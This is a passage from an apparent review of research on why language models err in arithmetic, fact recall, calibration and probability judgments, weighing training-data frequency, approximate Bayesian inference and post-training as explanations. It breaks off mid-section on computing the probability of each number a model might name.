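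GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 is the more common number. Razeghi and colleagues measured such gaps by subtracting the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of first numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J multiplied correctly 36% of the time overall, and the gap was 78 points. The gap rose to 90 points when they ranked questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

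Addition was easier for GPT-J, at 88% accuracy, and the gap between common and rare numbers was only 17 points. Razeghi and colleagues also replaced the plus sign with "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples. As the number of examples increased from 2 to 16, accuracy rose from 8% to 26%, but the gap also grew from 18 to 39 points, so most of the improvement came on common numbers. The exception was converting decades to years, where number frequency made very little difference. GPT-J was nearly perfect at this after eight examples, and the task only requires adding a zero.

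The size of these gaps is a poor guide to current systems, which are far better at arithmetic than GPT-J was. The result is mainly useful as evidence that a model can depend on the particular numbers in a question while it is still learning a procedure. It is also confounded, because the numbers that are common in text are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 47, whatever the training data.

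### The same fact in two orders

One way to deal with this confound is to keep the fact constant and change only the order of the names. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings. The footballer Diego Maradona had a much less famous brother, Raul. The open model OLMo 2 13B answered yes when asked whether Diego has a sibling named Raul, but not when asked whether Raul has a sibling named Diego.

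To test this on a larger scale, He and colleagues took pairs of entities from a public knowledge base and counted how often their names and aliases appeared in Dolma, the open corpus that accompanies the OLMo models. They called an entity frequent if it appeared at least 100,000 times. They asked the model about each fact in both orders, with up to 36 combinations of names, and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered yes to any version.

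Name order mattered most for marriages. When one spouse was frequent and the other appeared fewer than 1,000 times, OLMo 2 32B recognised 71% of the marriages with the frequent name first and 45% with the rare name first. The knowledge base lists the frequent spouse first for these facts, but the model also recognised more marriages with the frequent name first when the knowledge base listed the rare spouse first. For siblings the figures were 79% and 68%. The gap fell to 5 points when the rarer sibling appeared 1,000 to 10,000 times, and to less than 1 point above 10,000. Order made no significant difference when both names were frequent. It also made little difference for places that share a border, where the model recognised only about 14% of the facts involving the rarest places in either order.

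A difference in general difficulty cannot explain this result, because both questions contain the same names and have the same answer. But He and colleagues counted yes answers to true statements, so the gap could also arise if the model were more likely to answer yes whenever a famous name comes first. Asking about false pairs in both orders would help separate this bias from recall of the fact.

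He and colleagues conjecture that frequent entities are more often the subjects of sentences, and that subjects usually come before objects. A model trained to predict text from left to right would then see more examples that go from the famous name to the obscure one than the reverse. If they are right, the asymmetry needs both an imbalance in the text and a one-directional training task. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, although nobody outside their developers knows how much their training text overlaps with Dolma.

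### Marbles, trees and numbers

The preceding tasks have one right answer, but Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, studied prompts whose numbers imply a probability distribution over answers. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the colour of the marble he takes out. "Red" should get a probability of 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

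Lovering and colleagues wrote three sets of such prompts. The colours set has 165,000 problems about marbles, shirts and similar objects, with numbers from 1 to 999. The word-problem set has 33,600 short stories, such as one in which lightning strikes a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third set has 4,500 requests for a number drawn uniformly from a short interval. The researchers tested eight open models, each in a base and a tuned version, and four tuned OpenAI models. They read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of drawing samples, and added together the probabilities of variants such as "red" and "Red".

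The prompts for the tuned models included an explicit instruction to give probabilities that matched the numbers, so guessing the more likely colour did not follow it. This weakens the defence of GPT-4o's answer as the best single guess, which relies on red being slightly more likely.

Lovering and colleagues scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. For a bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles, putting everything on white scores 0.48 and putting everything on purple scores 0.93. Across the colours set, GPT-3.5 scored 0.30, the best of the tuned models, and GPT-4o scored 0.40. A crude rule that always gives 70% to the larger group scored 0.15, better than every model. On word problems the same rule scored 0.17, and no tuned model scored below 0.48.

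The tuned models failed mainly by putting too much probability on one option. On colours, tuning reduced the spread of the open models' answers by an average of 0.50 bits, where the correct distributions averaged only 0.81 bits. (A fair coin has a spread of 1 bit.) On the interval problems, the most probable number got 28% of the probability in base models and 66% in tuned ones, while an even distribution would have given it 23%. Tuning did help in one way, by making the models answer the question. On colours, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two named colours.

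The wording often affected which option a model favoured. GPT-4o mini frequently chose the colour mentioned first, regardless of the number of marbles of each colour, while Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the second. The colour words also mattered. With purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini gave purple most of the probability for all 100 pairs of numbers tested. When white came first, it tended to choose whichever colour had more marbles. Closely related models had similar preferences among colours, which Lovering and colleagues take as a sign that training data may play a large role. Similarities in the models' designs and later training could also explain this, though, and a preference for the first option is hard to explain by how often a colour word occurs.

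Lovering and colleagues tested frequency directly only for the numbers. They used infini-gram to count the numbers in Dolma, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training text. They defined each problem's frequency gap as the logarithm of the difference between the counts of its two numbers, and calculated rank correlations between this gap and the model's error. A positive correlation means that problems with larger gaps tended to have larger errors.

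| Models | Colours | Word problems | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight base models | +0.55 to +0.71 | +0.46 to +0.65 | −0.48 to −0.26 |
| Their tuned versions | −0.55 to +0.57 | −0.57 to +0.08 | −0.25 to +0.02 |
| Four tuned OpenAI models | −0.61 to −0.40 | −0.47 to −0.07 | −0.31 to −0.01 |

The effects in base models are large and consistent on colours and word problems. In many tuned models they disappear, or reverse so that a larger frequency gap goes with a smaller error. Lovering and colleagues conclude that number frequency affects calibration, worsening it in base models and improving it in tuned ones.

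The change of sign may have a simpler explanation. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so two numbers with very different frequencies often also differ greatly in size, such as 17 and 99. Choosing the larger group is nearly right for 17 and 99 but far off for 98 and 99, and the reverse is true of an even split. A model that always chose the larger group would therefore show a negative correlation, and one that split its probability evenly would show a positive one, even if neither was sensitive to frequency. On colours, only the OpenAI models and Gemma 2 27B mostly chose the larger group, and all of them had clearly negative correlations. This doesn't rule out a frequency effect, but a test would have to compare pairs with similar ratios and different counts.

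### Correlation and its alternatives

The same difficulty affects most evidence for the frequency account. Researchers do not assign frequencies to numbers, names or tasks, and whatever makes an item common can also make it easier. Round numbers, for example, are common because they are easy to calculate with. A famous person's relatives may appear in clearer and more repetitive sentences than an obscure person's.

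Some results are harder to explain this way. Reversing the order of two names leaves the fact unchanged, and the jump in GPT-4's accuracy at a cipher shift of 13 occurred where decoding should have been hardest. But even these comparisons rely on the frequencies already in the corpus. Researchers can control those frequencies directly by altering a corpus and training a new model on it.

### Answers and procedures

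Another approach is to estimate which training documents affected a particular answer. In principle, one could remove a document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents is impossible, so researchers approximate it with influence functions. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer and L is the training loss on a document x, the estimated influence of that document is

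−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the network's weights. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on x, shows how the weights would have to change to fit the document better or worse. H is the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how much a change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data. The first factor converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that giving the document slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

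In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or the solution of a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

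The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample, and the intermediate results were usually missing too. The top documents for these questions often contained a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope.

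Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. This correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, but not among factual questions. Individual documents also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models applied a general procedure learned from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers.

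This counts against the simplest version of the frequency account, in which a model gets 24 × 18 right because those numbers often appeared near 432 in its training text. But Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that each model got right at least 80% of the time, so they studied procedures the models had largely mastered. Razeghi and colleagues found their largest gaps in multiplication, which GPT-J had not mastered. The two results are compatible if a model relies on familiar combinations of numbers until it learns a reliable method. The smaller gaps for addition and for converting decades fit this explanation, although high accuracy also leaves less room for a gap.

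Ruis and colleagues examined a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so their method could have missed influential documents. To keep the calculation feasible, they considered only part of each network's weights and assumed that instruction tuning had not changed the curvature term. They did check the method in a smaller setting, by removing the documents it ranked as influential from a fine-tuning set and retraining the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

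A supporter of the frequency account can reply that documents showing a procedure are also training data. On this view, the relevant count is how often the corpus demonstrates a method, which is close to the task frequency that McCoy and colleagues tested with ciphers. Code is also heavily represented among the most influential documents, both helpful and harmful, which suggests that the mix of data matters for reasoning.

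The reply is fair, but it makes the account harder to test. A program can count "24" in the Pile, but counting demonstrations of multiplication requires deciding what qualifies as one. If every document's influence is treated as a frequency effect, no result could contradict the account. Testing it requires specifying the relevant count in advance and predicting errors from that count. Influence scores also can't show whether the data or the objective matters more, because the calculation keeps the training loss fixed and varies only the weight of each document. A network trained on the same corpus with a different loss would also have influential documents, possibly different ones.

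## The case that probability judgments come from approximate Bayesian inference

When someone asks a language model how likely rain is, it replies with a number written as text. The frequency account explains that number as a reflection of what usually follows such questions in the corpus. The Bayesian account treats it as an estimate that combines prior expectations with the evidence in the prompt, roughly according to Bayes' rule. The strongest version of the Bayesian account uses next-token training to explain both the average error of these estimates and how much they vary when the question is repeated.

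### Coherence

It is hard to show that a single probability is wrong. If a model gives rain a 40% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Several probabilities together, however, can contradict each other whatever happens. A set of judgments is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. One of these rules says that for any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

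Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of rain, a 50% chance of cold, a 30% chance of both and a 75% chance of at least one. Each answer looks plausible, but the first two should add up to the same total as the last two, and they add up to 90% and 105%. Given the first three answers, the last should have been 60%.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical reason why incoherent probability judgments matter, which is that they expose anyone who acts on them to a sure loss. Suppose a trader accepts the model's probabilities as prices for tickets that each pay $1 if an event happens. The trader sells a rain ticket and a cold ticket for 90 cents in total, and buys a "both" ticket and an "at least one" ticket for $1.05. Each pair pays $2 if the day is rainy and cold, $1 if it is only one of these, and nothing otherwise, so the trader loses 15 cents whatever the weather.

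Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate. For example, someone could give a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. But Leitgeb and Pettigrew proved that for every incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies.

### The same incoherence as in people

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as icy and snowy. The other half were political or social, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, the models gave six probabilities: one for each event, one for both, one for at least one, and one for each event without the other. Each question went in a separate prompt that asked for only a number.

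Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight identities that equal zero for any coherent judge. The rule above becomes one of them when all its terms are moved to one side, giving two positive terms and two negative ones. If a bias raises every answer by the same amount, it cancels out, so this identity can average zero even for a badly biased judge. The bias shows up in identities with more positive terms than negative ones, such as

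P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

An error of 0.1 in every answer leaves a deviation of 0.1 in an identity with one surplus positive term and 0.2 in an identity with two. When computed from people's answers, the balanced identities average close to zero, those with one surplus term average above zero, and those with two average about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same pattern. A judge who answered 50% to every question would deviate by 0.5 with one surplus term and by 1 with two. The larger model in each family came closer to zero than the smaller one, but none was fully coherent.

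Zhu and Griffiths also submitted each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, so a plot of variance against the mean is an upside-down U. Repeated human judgments vary in the same way.

This curve is weaker evidence than it may seem, because numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m), so their spread has to shrink as m approaches 0 or 1. The identities are not decisive either, since the judge who always answers 50% would produce the same pattern in an extreme form. An explanation has to account for the size of the effects as well as their shape.

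### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths draw on the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability p for an event but cannot access it directly. Instead, the person brings N cases to mind and counts the number x in which the event happens. The obvious estimate is x/N, but if the event happens in none of five cases, that estimate is 0%, which is too extreme for so little evidence.

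The sampler avoids this by adding a prior, which works as if the person had already seen b cases with the event and b without it. The estimate becomes (x + b)/(N + 2b). Since x averages Np over many repetitions, the mean estimate is

(Np + b)/(N + 2b).

With N = 5, b = 1 and p = 0.1, an underlying 10% becomes a stated 1.5/7, or about 21%, on average. By the same formula, 90% becomes 79% and 50% does not change.

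This pull towards the middle makes the answers incoherent even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The formula adds b/(N + 2b) to every answer, which is 1/7 here, or about 0.14. These additions cancel in a balanced identity, but an identity with one surplus term deviates by 0.14 and an identity with two deviates by 0.29. With 50 cases instead of five, the deviations fall to 0.02 and 0.04.

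The formula also fits two human patterns that *Beyond Calibration* lists. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, but their probabilities for three or more options that cover every possibility add up to more than 100%. For a sampler with N = 5 and b = 1, the total averages exactly 100% for two options and 114% for three.

The variance of the estimate is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2b)², which produces the upside-down U. In the same example, repeated answers have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when p is 0.1 and 16 points when p is 0.5. Drawing more cases lowers the curve, and a stronger prior narrows it. The larger models had lower and wider curves, as if they drew more cases and relied less on the prior.

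A rival theory by Costello and Watts explains the same human data without a prior. In their theory, people sometimes misread the cases they bring to mind. If the chance of misreading a case is d, the mean estimate of an underlying probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 1/7, this formula matches the Bayesian Sampler's for every p, so an underlying 10% again becomes 21%. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the theories, but they prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-token training has a mathematical connection to Bayesian inference.

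### From next-token prediction to Bayesian inference

The connection applies to exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same when their items change places. Repeated flips of one coin are exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem says that such a sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity θ, such as the coin's bias, and then drawn every item independently given θ. It follows that

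P(next | earlier) = ∫ P(next | θ) P(θ | earlier) dθ.

The right side is a Bayesian prediction. It averages the predictions of all possible biases, weighting each by its probability given the flips so far. The left side is the quantity that next-token training rewards a network for matching. Suppose a corpus contains many sequences of flips, each from a different coin, with every bias equally common. After three heads in four flips, the next flip in the corpus is heads (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) of the time, or two thirds. A network that predicts this corpus as well as possible must also output two thirds, so it will look Bayesian whatever its internal workings. Researchers call this implicit Bayesian inference.

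Zhu and Griffiths extend the argument to questions about events by treating the event's probability as θ and the question as the evidence. They assume that the model reports θ truthfully and that its most likely answer is close to its average answer. The answer is then the mean of a posterior distribution, as in the Bayesian Sampler.

This extension, which Zhu and Griffiths present as a conjecture, is much less secure than the coin-flip result. Word order matters in text, so tokens are not exchangeable, though Zhu and Griffiths suggest that exchangeability may hold approximately at the level of meaning. The sampler's evidence consists of N imagined cases, but Zhu and Griffiths do not identify anything in a network that corresponds to them. There is also no obvious reason why a prior learned from a corpus should be symmetric around 50%. Most importantly, next-token training rewards a network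 for predicting the number that a writer would put after the question, which may differ from the probability of the event.

### Updating on coin flips

The argument is better supported when the prompt itself is a sequence of coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave such sequences to small open models, both base and tuned, and measured the probabilities they gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads made little difference, and it generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. The tuned models used this information somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

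Example flips in the prompt brought the models' probabilities closer to the coin's actual bias than descriptions did. Three flips made a large difference, although some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models mostly update correctly and that their errors come mainly from poor priors.

A test with a changing coin complicates that conclusion. The coin landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating weights every flip equally, but the models reacted more strongly to recent flips. Gupta and colleagues described this with a discount factor that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence with each new flip, so a value of 1 means earlier flips keep their full weight. The best fit was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its tuned version. At 0.47, the latest flip makes up more than half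 of the estimate.

Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin's bias might change, but this coin's bias changed only once in 100 flips, so such a short memory is hard to justify. Tuning also lowered the factor for Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.31, but raised it for Mistral 7B from 0.69 to 0.91. The updating rule therefore varies considerably between models that all began with next-token training.

Bayesian updating is also hard to distinguish from simpler methods when sequences are long. After 25 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely would predict heads with a probability of 25.5%. A program that copied the observed frequency would give 25%. The two predictions differ noticeably only in the first few flips, when the prior still matters.

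*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on seven tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models usually saw one coin flip per message and predicted the next by choosing between two letters. Their predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But the small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the large models' predictions often moved almost to 0% or 100% when the evidence supported a far more moderate probability.

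The models' error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages, which would make no difference to a Bayesian. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all 100 in a single message. The larger models were less sensitive to the division. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues reported is "highly circumstantial" in current models.

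The large models' overconfidence may have another explanation, though. Samanta and colleagues treated the probability a model gave to the letter for heads as its estimate of the coin's bias, but the prompt said "Predict the next flip". Wagner and Abend's distinction implies that a model could know the bias exactly and still put nearly all its probability on the more likely side. Asking the model to state the bias in words would help distinguish poor updating from confident guessing.

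In a second BayesBench task, models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had produced a list of ratings, then predict how that viewer would rate another film. A Bayesian would predict a rating for each type and average the predictions, weighting each by the probability of that type. The researchers replaced the film titles with labels so that the models could not rely on what they knew about the films. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was closer than the 3-billion-parameter one to the Bayesian answer about the viewer's type (a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.61), but further from the Bayesian rating prediction (0.53, compared with 0.28). Several models predicted ratings better when the prompt stated their own best guess about the viewer's type.

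A model whose answers all came from one Bayesian calculation would not need this reminder. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because they were given only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings. Choosing a single best rating would also count as overconfidence by this measure.

### The law of total probability

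A more direct test of whether a model's judgments fit together is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

Here z stands for the possible states of something unknown. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example of a textile plant that may close. A newspaper has reported on the plant, either carefully or carelessly. Given the newspaper's record and the other reports, the chance that it is careless is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

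Potash asked seven frontier models for each of these numbers in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. These were about the reliability of sources, the cause of a machine fault, or claims that combined several linked statements, with invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. The main analysis covers 90 items, 60 of which describe probabilities only in words such as "usually".

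For each item, Potash compared the model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some questions were asked in three wordings, which made it possible to distinguish a persistent inconsistency from answers that changed with the wording.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Average direction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
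|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The mean gap varied about 4.5-fold between models and was less than 2 percentage points for the two most coherent. The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of questions, so a few large errors can raise it above the mean gap. Models with larger persistent gaps were mostly too high on some items and too low on others, so a fixed correction would not help. Answers with large gaps also tended to be further from the truth.

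Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol but had a larger gap. These models differ in many other ways, so comparisons within each model are more informative. Potash compared each model's answers to different wordings of the same question and found that answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

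Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's own training rather than a shared heuristic. But the Bayesian Sampler would not produce a common direction across items either. With N = 5 and b = 1, the direct answer about the textile plant becomes 36.2%. The other four probabilities become 32.7%, 67.3%, 22.4% and 41.0%, which combine to 34.9%. The direct answer is 1.3 points above the combined figure for this item, where the more likely state (a careless paper) also makes closure more likely, but it would be below the combined figure for an item where the more likely state made closure less likely.

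For a given item with two possible states, though, the direction of the error does not depend on N or b, so if all the models were samplers with the same underlying probabilities, they should be wrong in the same direction. On linked claims described only in words, DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 higher than their parts implied, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower. This counts somewhat against a single sampler behind all the models. The evidence is limited because each group of items is small and the models may have interpreted words such as "usually" differently.

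The errors also nearly disappeared on the source and fault questions that stated every number. Reasoning models can work out these answers in writing, which would make the answers coherent whether or not next-token training had taught the models to make Bayesian judgments. The errors were largest on the linked claims described only in words, with mean gaps of up to 0.80.

### Repeated estimates and human judgments

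If a stated probability is a noisy sample, averaging several samples might give a better estimate. Jhang (2026) tested a version of this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* by asking models for five weighted estimates in one reply. The results were mixed. When told that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, gpt-oss-120b was about 10 percentage points further from 100% with five estimates than with one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about 4 points closer.

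In a follow-up, asking the models for weights raised the average error on Bayesian word problems by 2.75 points. Using a weighted average of the same five estimates instead of a plain one changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself had altered the models' answers.

These results do not refute the Bayesian Sampler, because five numbers in one reply are not independent. Even if the replies were independent, averaging them would remove only the random variation. In the earlier example, the average of many replies would approach 21% rather than the underlying 10%.

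Jhang also asked for related probabilities either separately or in one reply. When questions about descriptions of people were asked separately, four of the six model configurations gave a combination of two facts a probability 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to the less likely of the two, than when they were asked together. One plausible reason is that a model answering everything at once can adjust each number to fit the others. Coherence would then depend on what is already in the prompt or reply as well as on the underlying judgments.

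Current models also differ from people in ways the 2024 results did not suggest. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 everyday inferences, such as whether crops perished after a drought. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings of each on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked eight reasoning models to rate each one 30 times. The models largely agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely inferences. But they rarely gave ratings near the middle, even where people did, and their answers almost always varied less than people's. Gemini 3's varied less on every item.

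Avoiding the middle is the opposite of what the Bayesian Sampler predicts, because the sampler pulls every estimate towards 50%, most strongly when it has drawn few cases. It could produce extreme ratings only if the underlying probabilities were even more extreme. The models in this study were newer than those Zhu and Griffiths tested and had been through reasoning training, so the older results may still hold for the older models.

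In a smaller comparison, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a different kind of mismatch. People and models judged statements about whether men or women were more likely to be firefighters, butchers or construction workers. People accepted the answer that used these gender differences about equally often for all three jobs. Claude accepted it in 61% of trials about firefighters but in almost none about butchers or construction workers. GPT-4o never accepted it for firefighters but did in 44% of trials about construction workers. One general rule for using base rates would not easily produce such uneven results.

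### Inference or imitation

In the Bayesian account, the next-token objective explains why a model updates on evidence, and the training data supply its prior. The preference for heads fits this account if writers mention heads more often than tails, but Gupta and colleagues did not count how often they mention either.

The training data affect how strongly a next-token predictor updates as well as where it starts. If every coin in a corpus landed on heads 60% of the time, a perfect predictor would always give heads a 60% probability, however many tails it had just seen. It learns to update only if the corpus contains coins with different biases. A network that perfectly minimised squared error would make the same updates, so they are not specific to the next-token loss.

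Calling a model Bayesian also explains little if its prior can be anything. As with the ciphers, Bayes' rule alone doesn't rule out any pattern of answers. Researchers can test the account only if they measure the prior separately or check several judgments against each other, as the coherence tests do.

The main rival explanation for the 2024 results is that models imitate the human judgments in their training text. That text contains many forecasts and guesses by people, whose judgments are already pulled towards the middle of the scale. A model that reproduced the numbers people write would show the same incoherence without doing any inference about the events. This would explain the resemblance between models and people that Zhu and Griffiths found.

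Simple imitation does not easily explain the newer results. A model that matched the distribution of human answers should vary as much as people do, but the reasoning models that Kamath and colleagues tested almost never did. Jhang also cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rules of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's. Post-training could have removed an earlier resemblance to human judgments, though, so the same tests on base models would be more informative.

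The coin-flip results give limited support to the inference account, because a base model continuing a list of flips adjusts to the evidence with no stated human judgment to copy. But they show only that the model can pick up a frequency from a sequence, and a question about Greece leaving the European Union contains no such sequence.

Repeated judgments offer a stricter test. In the Bayesian Sampler, the same N and b determine both how much the answers vary and how far they are pulled towards 50%. Researchers could estimate both from the variation, then check whether those estimates predict the deviations in the identities. A model that imitated many people would also reproduce the disagreements between them, so the prediction should fail.

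The most direct test would be to train small models on text about events whose probabilities are known. If the text recorded only what happened, and never anyone's opinion of how likely it was, a model would have no human judgments to imitate, so any pull towards 50% would have to come from something other than imitation.

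## The case that post-training drives behaviour

A base model and the model tuned from it share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a pretraining objective, so if they behave differently on the same task, the cause must come after pretraining. On the post-training account, many oddities commonly blamed on next-token prediction or web text first appear, or become severe, during post-training. In the strongest version of this account, pretraining leaves a model with a broad spread of plausible answers, and post-training moves most of the probability onto one of them.

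Much of the evidence for the other accounts can't be used to test whether post-training drives behaviour. Most of the results on ciphers come from GPT-4 and o1, which are tuned models whose base versions OpenAI has not released. Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is a better test because it holds pretraining fixed, but the prompt must also be the same. Tuned models usually receive requests in a chat format and often begin their replies with a word such as "Sure". A base model continues a document, so it may follow a request for a number with another request. For a fair comparison, both models should produce the number at the same point in the text, after the same wording and at the same temperature.

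Even a perfect comparison between a base model and its tuned version treats post-training as a single step, although supervised tuning changes the data and preference training changes the objective. When the two models share a bias, the comparison also can't show whether the bias came from the pretraining objective, the corpus or the architecture.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Meta made one of these versions, and the other three came from Tulu 3, an open recipe that releases a model after each stage: supervised tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without training a separate scoring network.

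Each model was asked repeatedly for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models were less uniform than a real random number generator, but the tuned models deviated from uniform at least roughly ten times as much. Of the four tuned models, Meta's version answered 7 most of the time, and the version with only supervised tuning deviated least. Raising the temperature did not close the gap. Even when a tuned model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, its numbers were less uniform, because much of the added probability went to invalid replies.

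When the prompt asked for ten numbers in one reply, the tuned models covered the range more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four were closer to uniform than the base model. But this was partly because they avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models' replies most often contained three repeats, while every tuned model's replies most often contained none.

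In some games, being predictable is a disadvantage. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that used the model's move probabilities to counter its most likely move. In a hide-and-seek game, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
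|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

A perfectly random player would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek. The base models scored well below this but did better than every tuned version. No single stage caused the decline. In rock-paper-scissors, supervised tuning lowered scores by only 4 to 6 points, and DPO lowered them by another 10 to 13. In hide-and-seek, supervised tuning lowered scores by 45 to 52 points, more than any later stage did.

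West and Potts also ran small poetry contests with the 70-billion-parameter models. Human judges compared pairs of four-line poems on four everyday topics, with five poems per model on each topic. The judges rated a base-model poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore reward pleasant poems, although four topics are too few to show how general the pattern is.

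West and Potts sometimes reworded the instructions for the base models, so the prompts differed slightly. The base models' most common answer was already 7, though by a much smaller margin, so tuning may have amplified an existing preference.

### Computing the probability of every number

Drawing samples gives only a rough picture of which numbers a model favours. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the probability of every integer from 1 to N, for five values of N up to 100. The prompt asked for a random integer in the range and told the model to reply with only the number. For each integer n,

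P(n) = Σ [P(v₁) × P(v₂ | v₁) × …] × P(stop | v).

The sum runs over the spellings v of the number, where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens of each spelling. Every probability is also conditional on the prompt. Many tokenisers use different tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so Ansari scored both and added the results.

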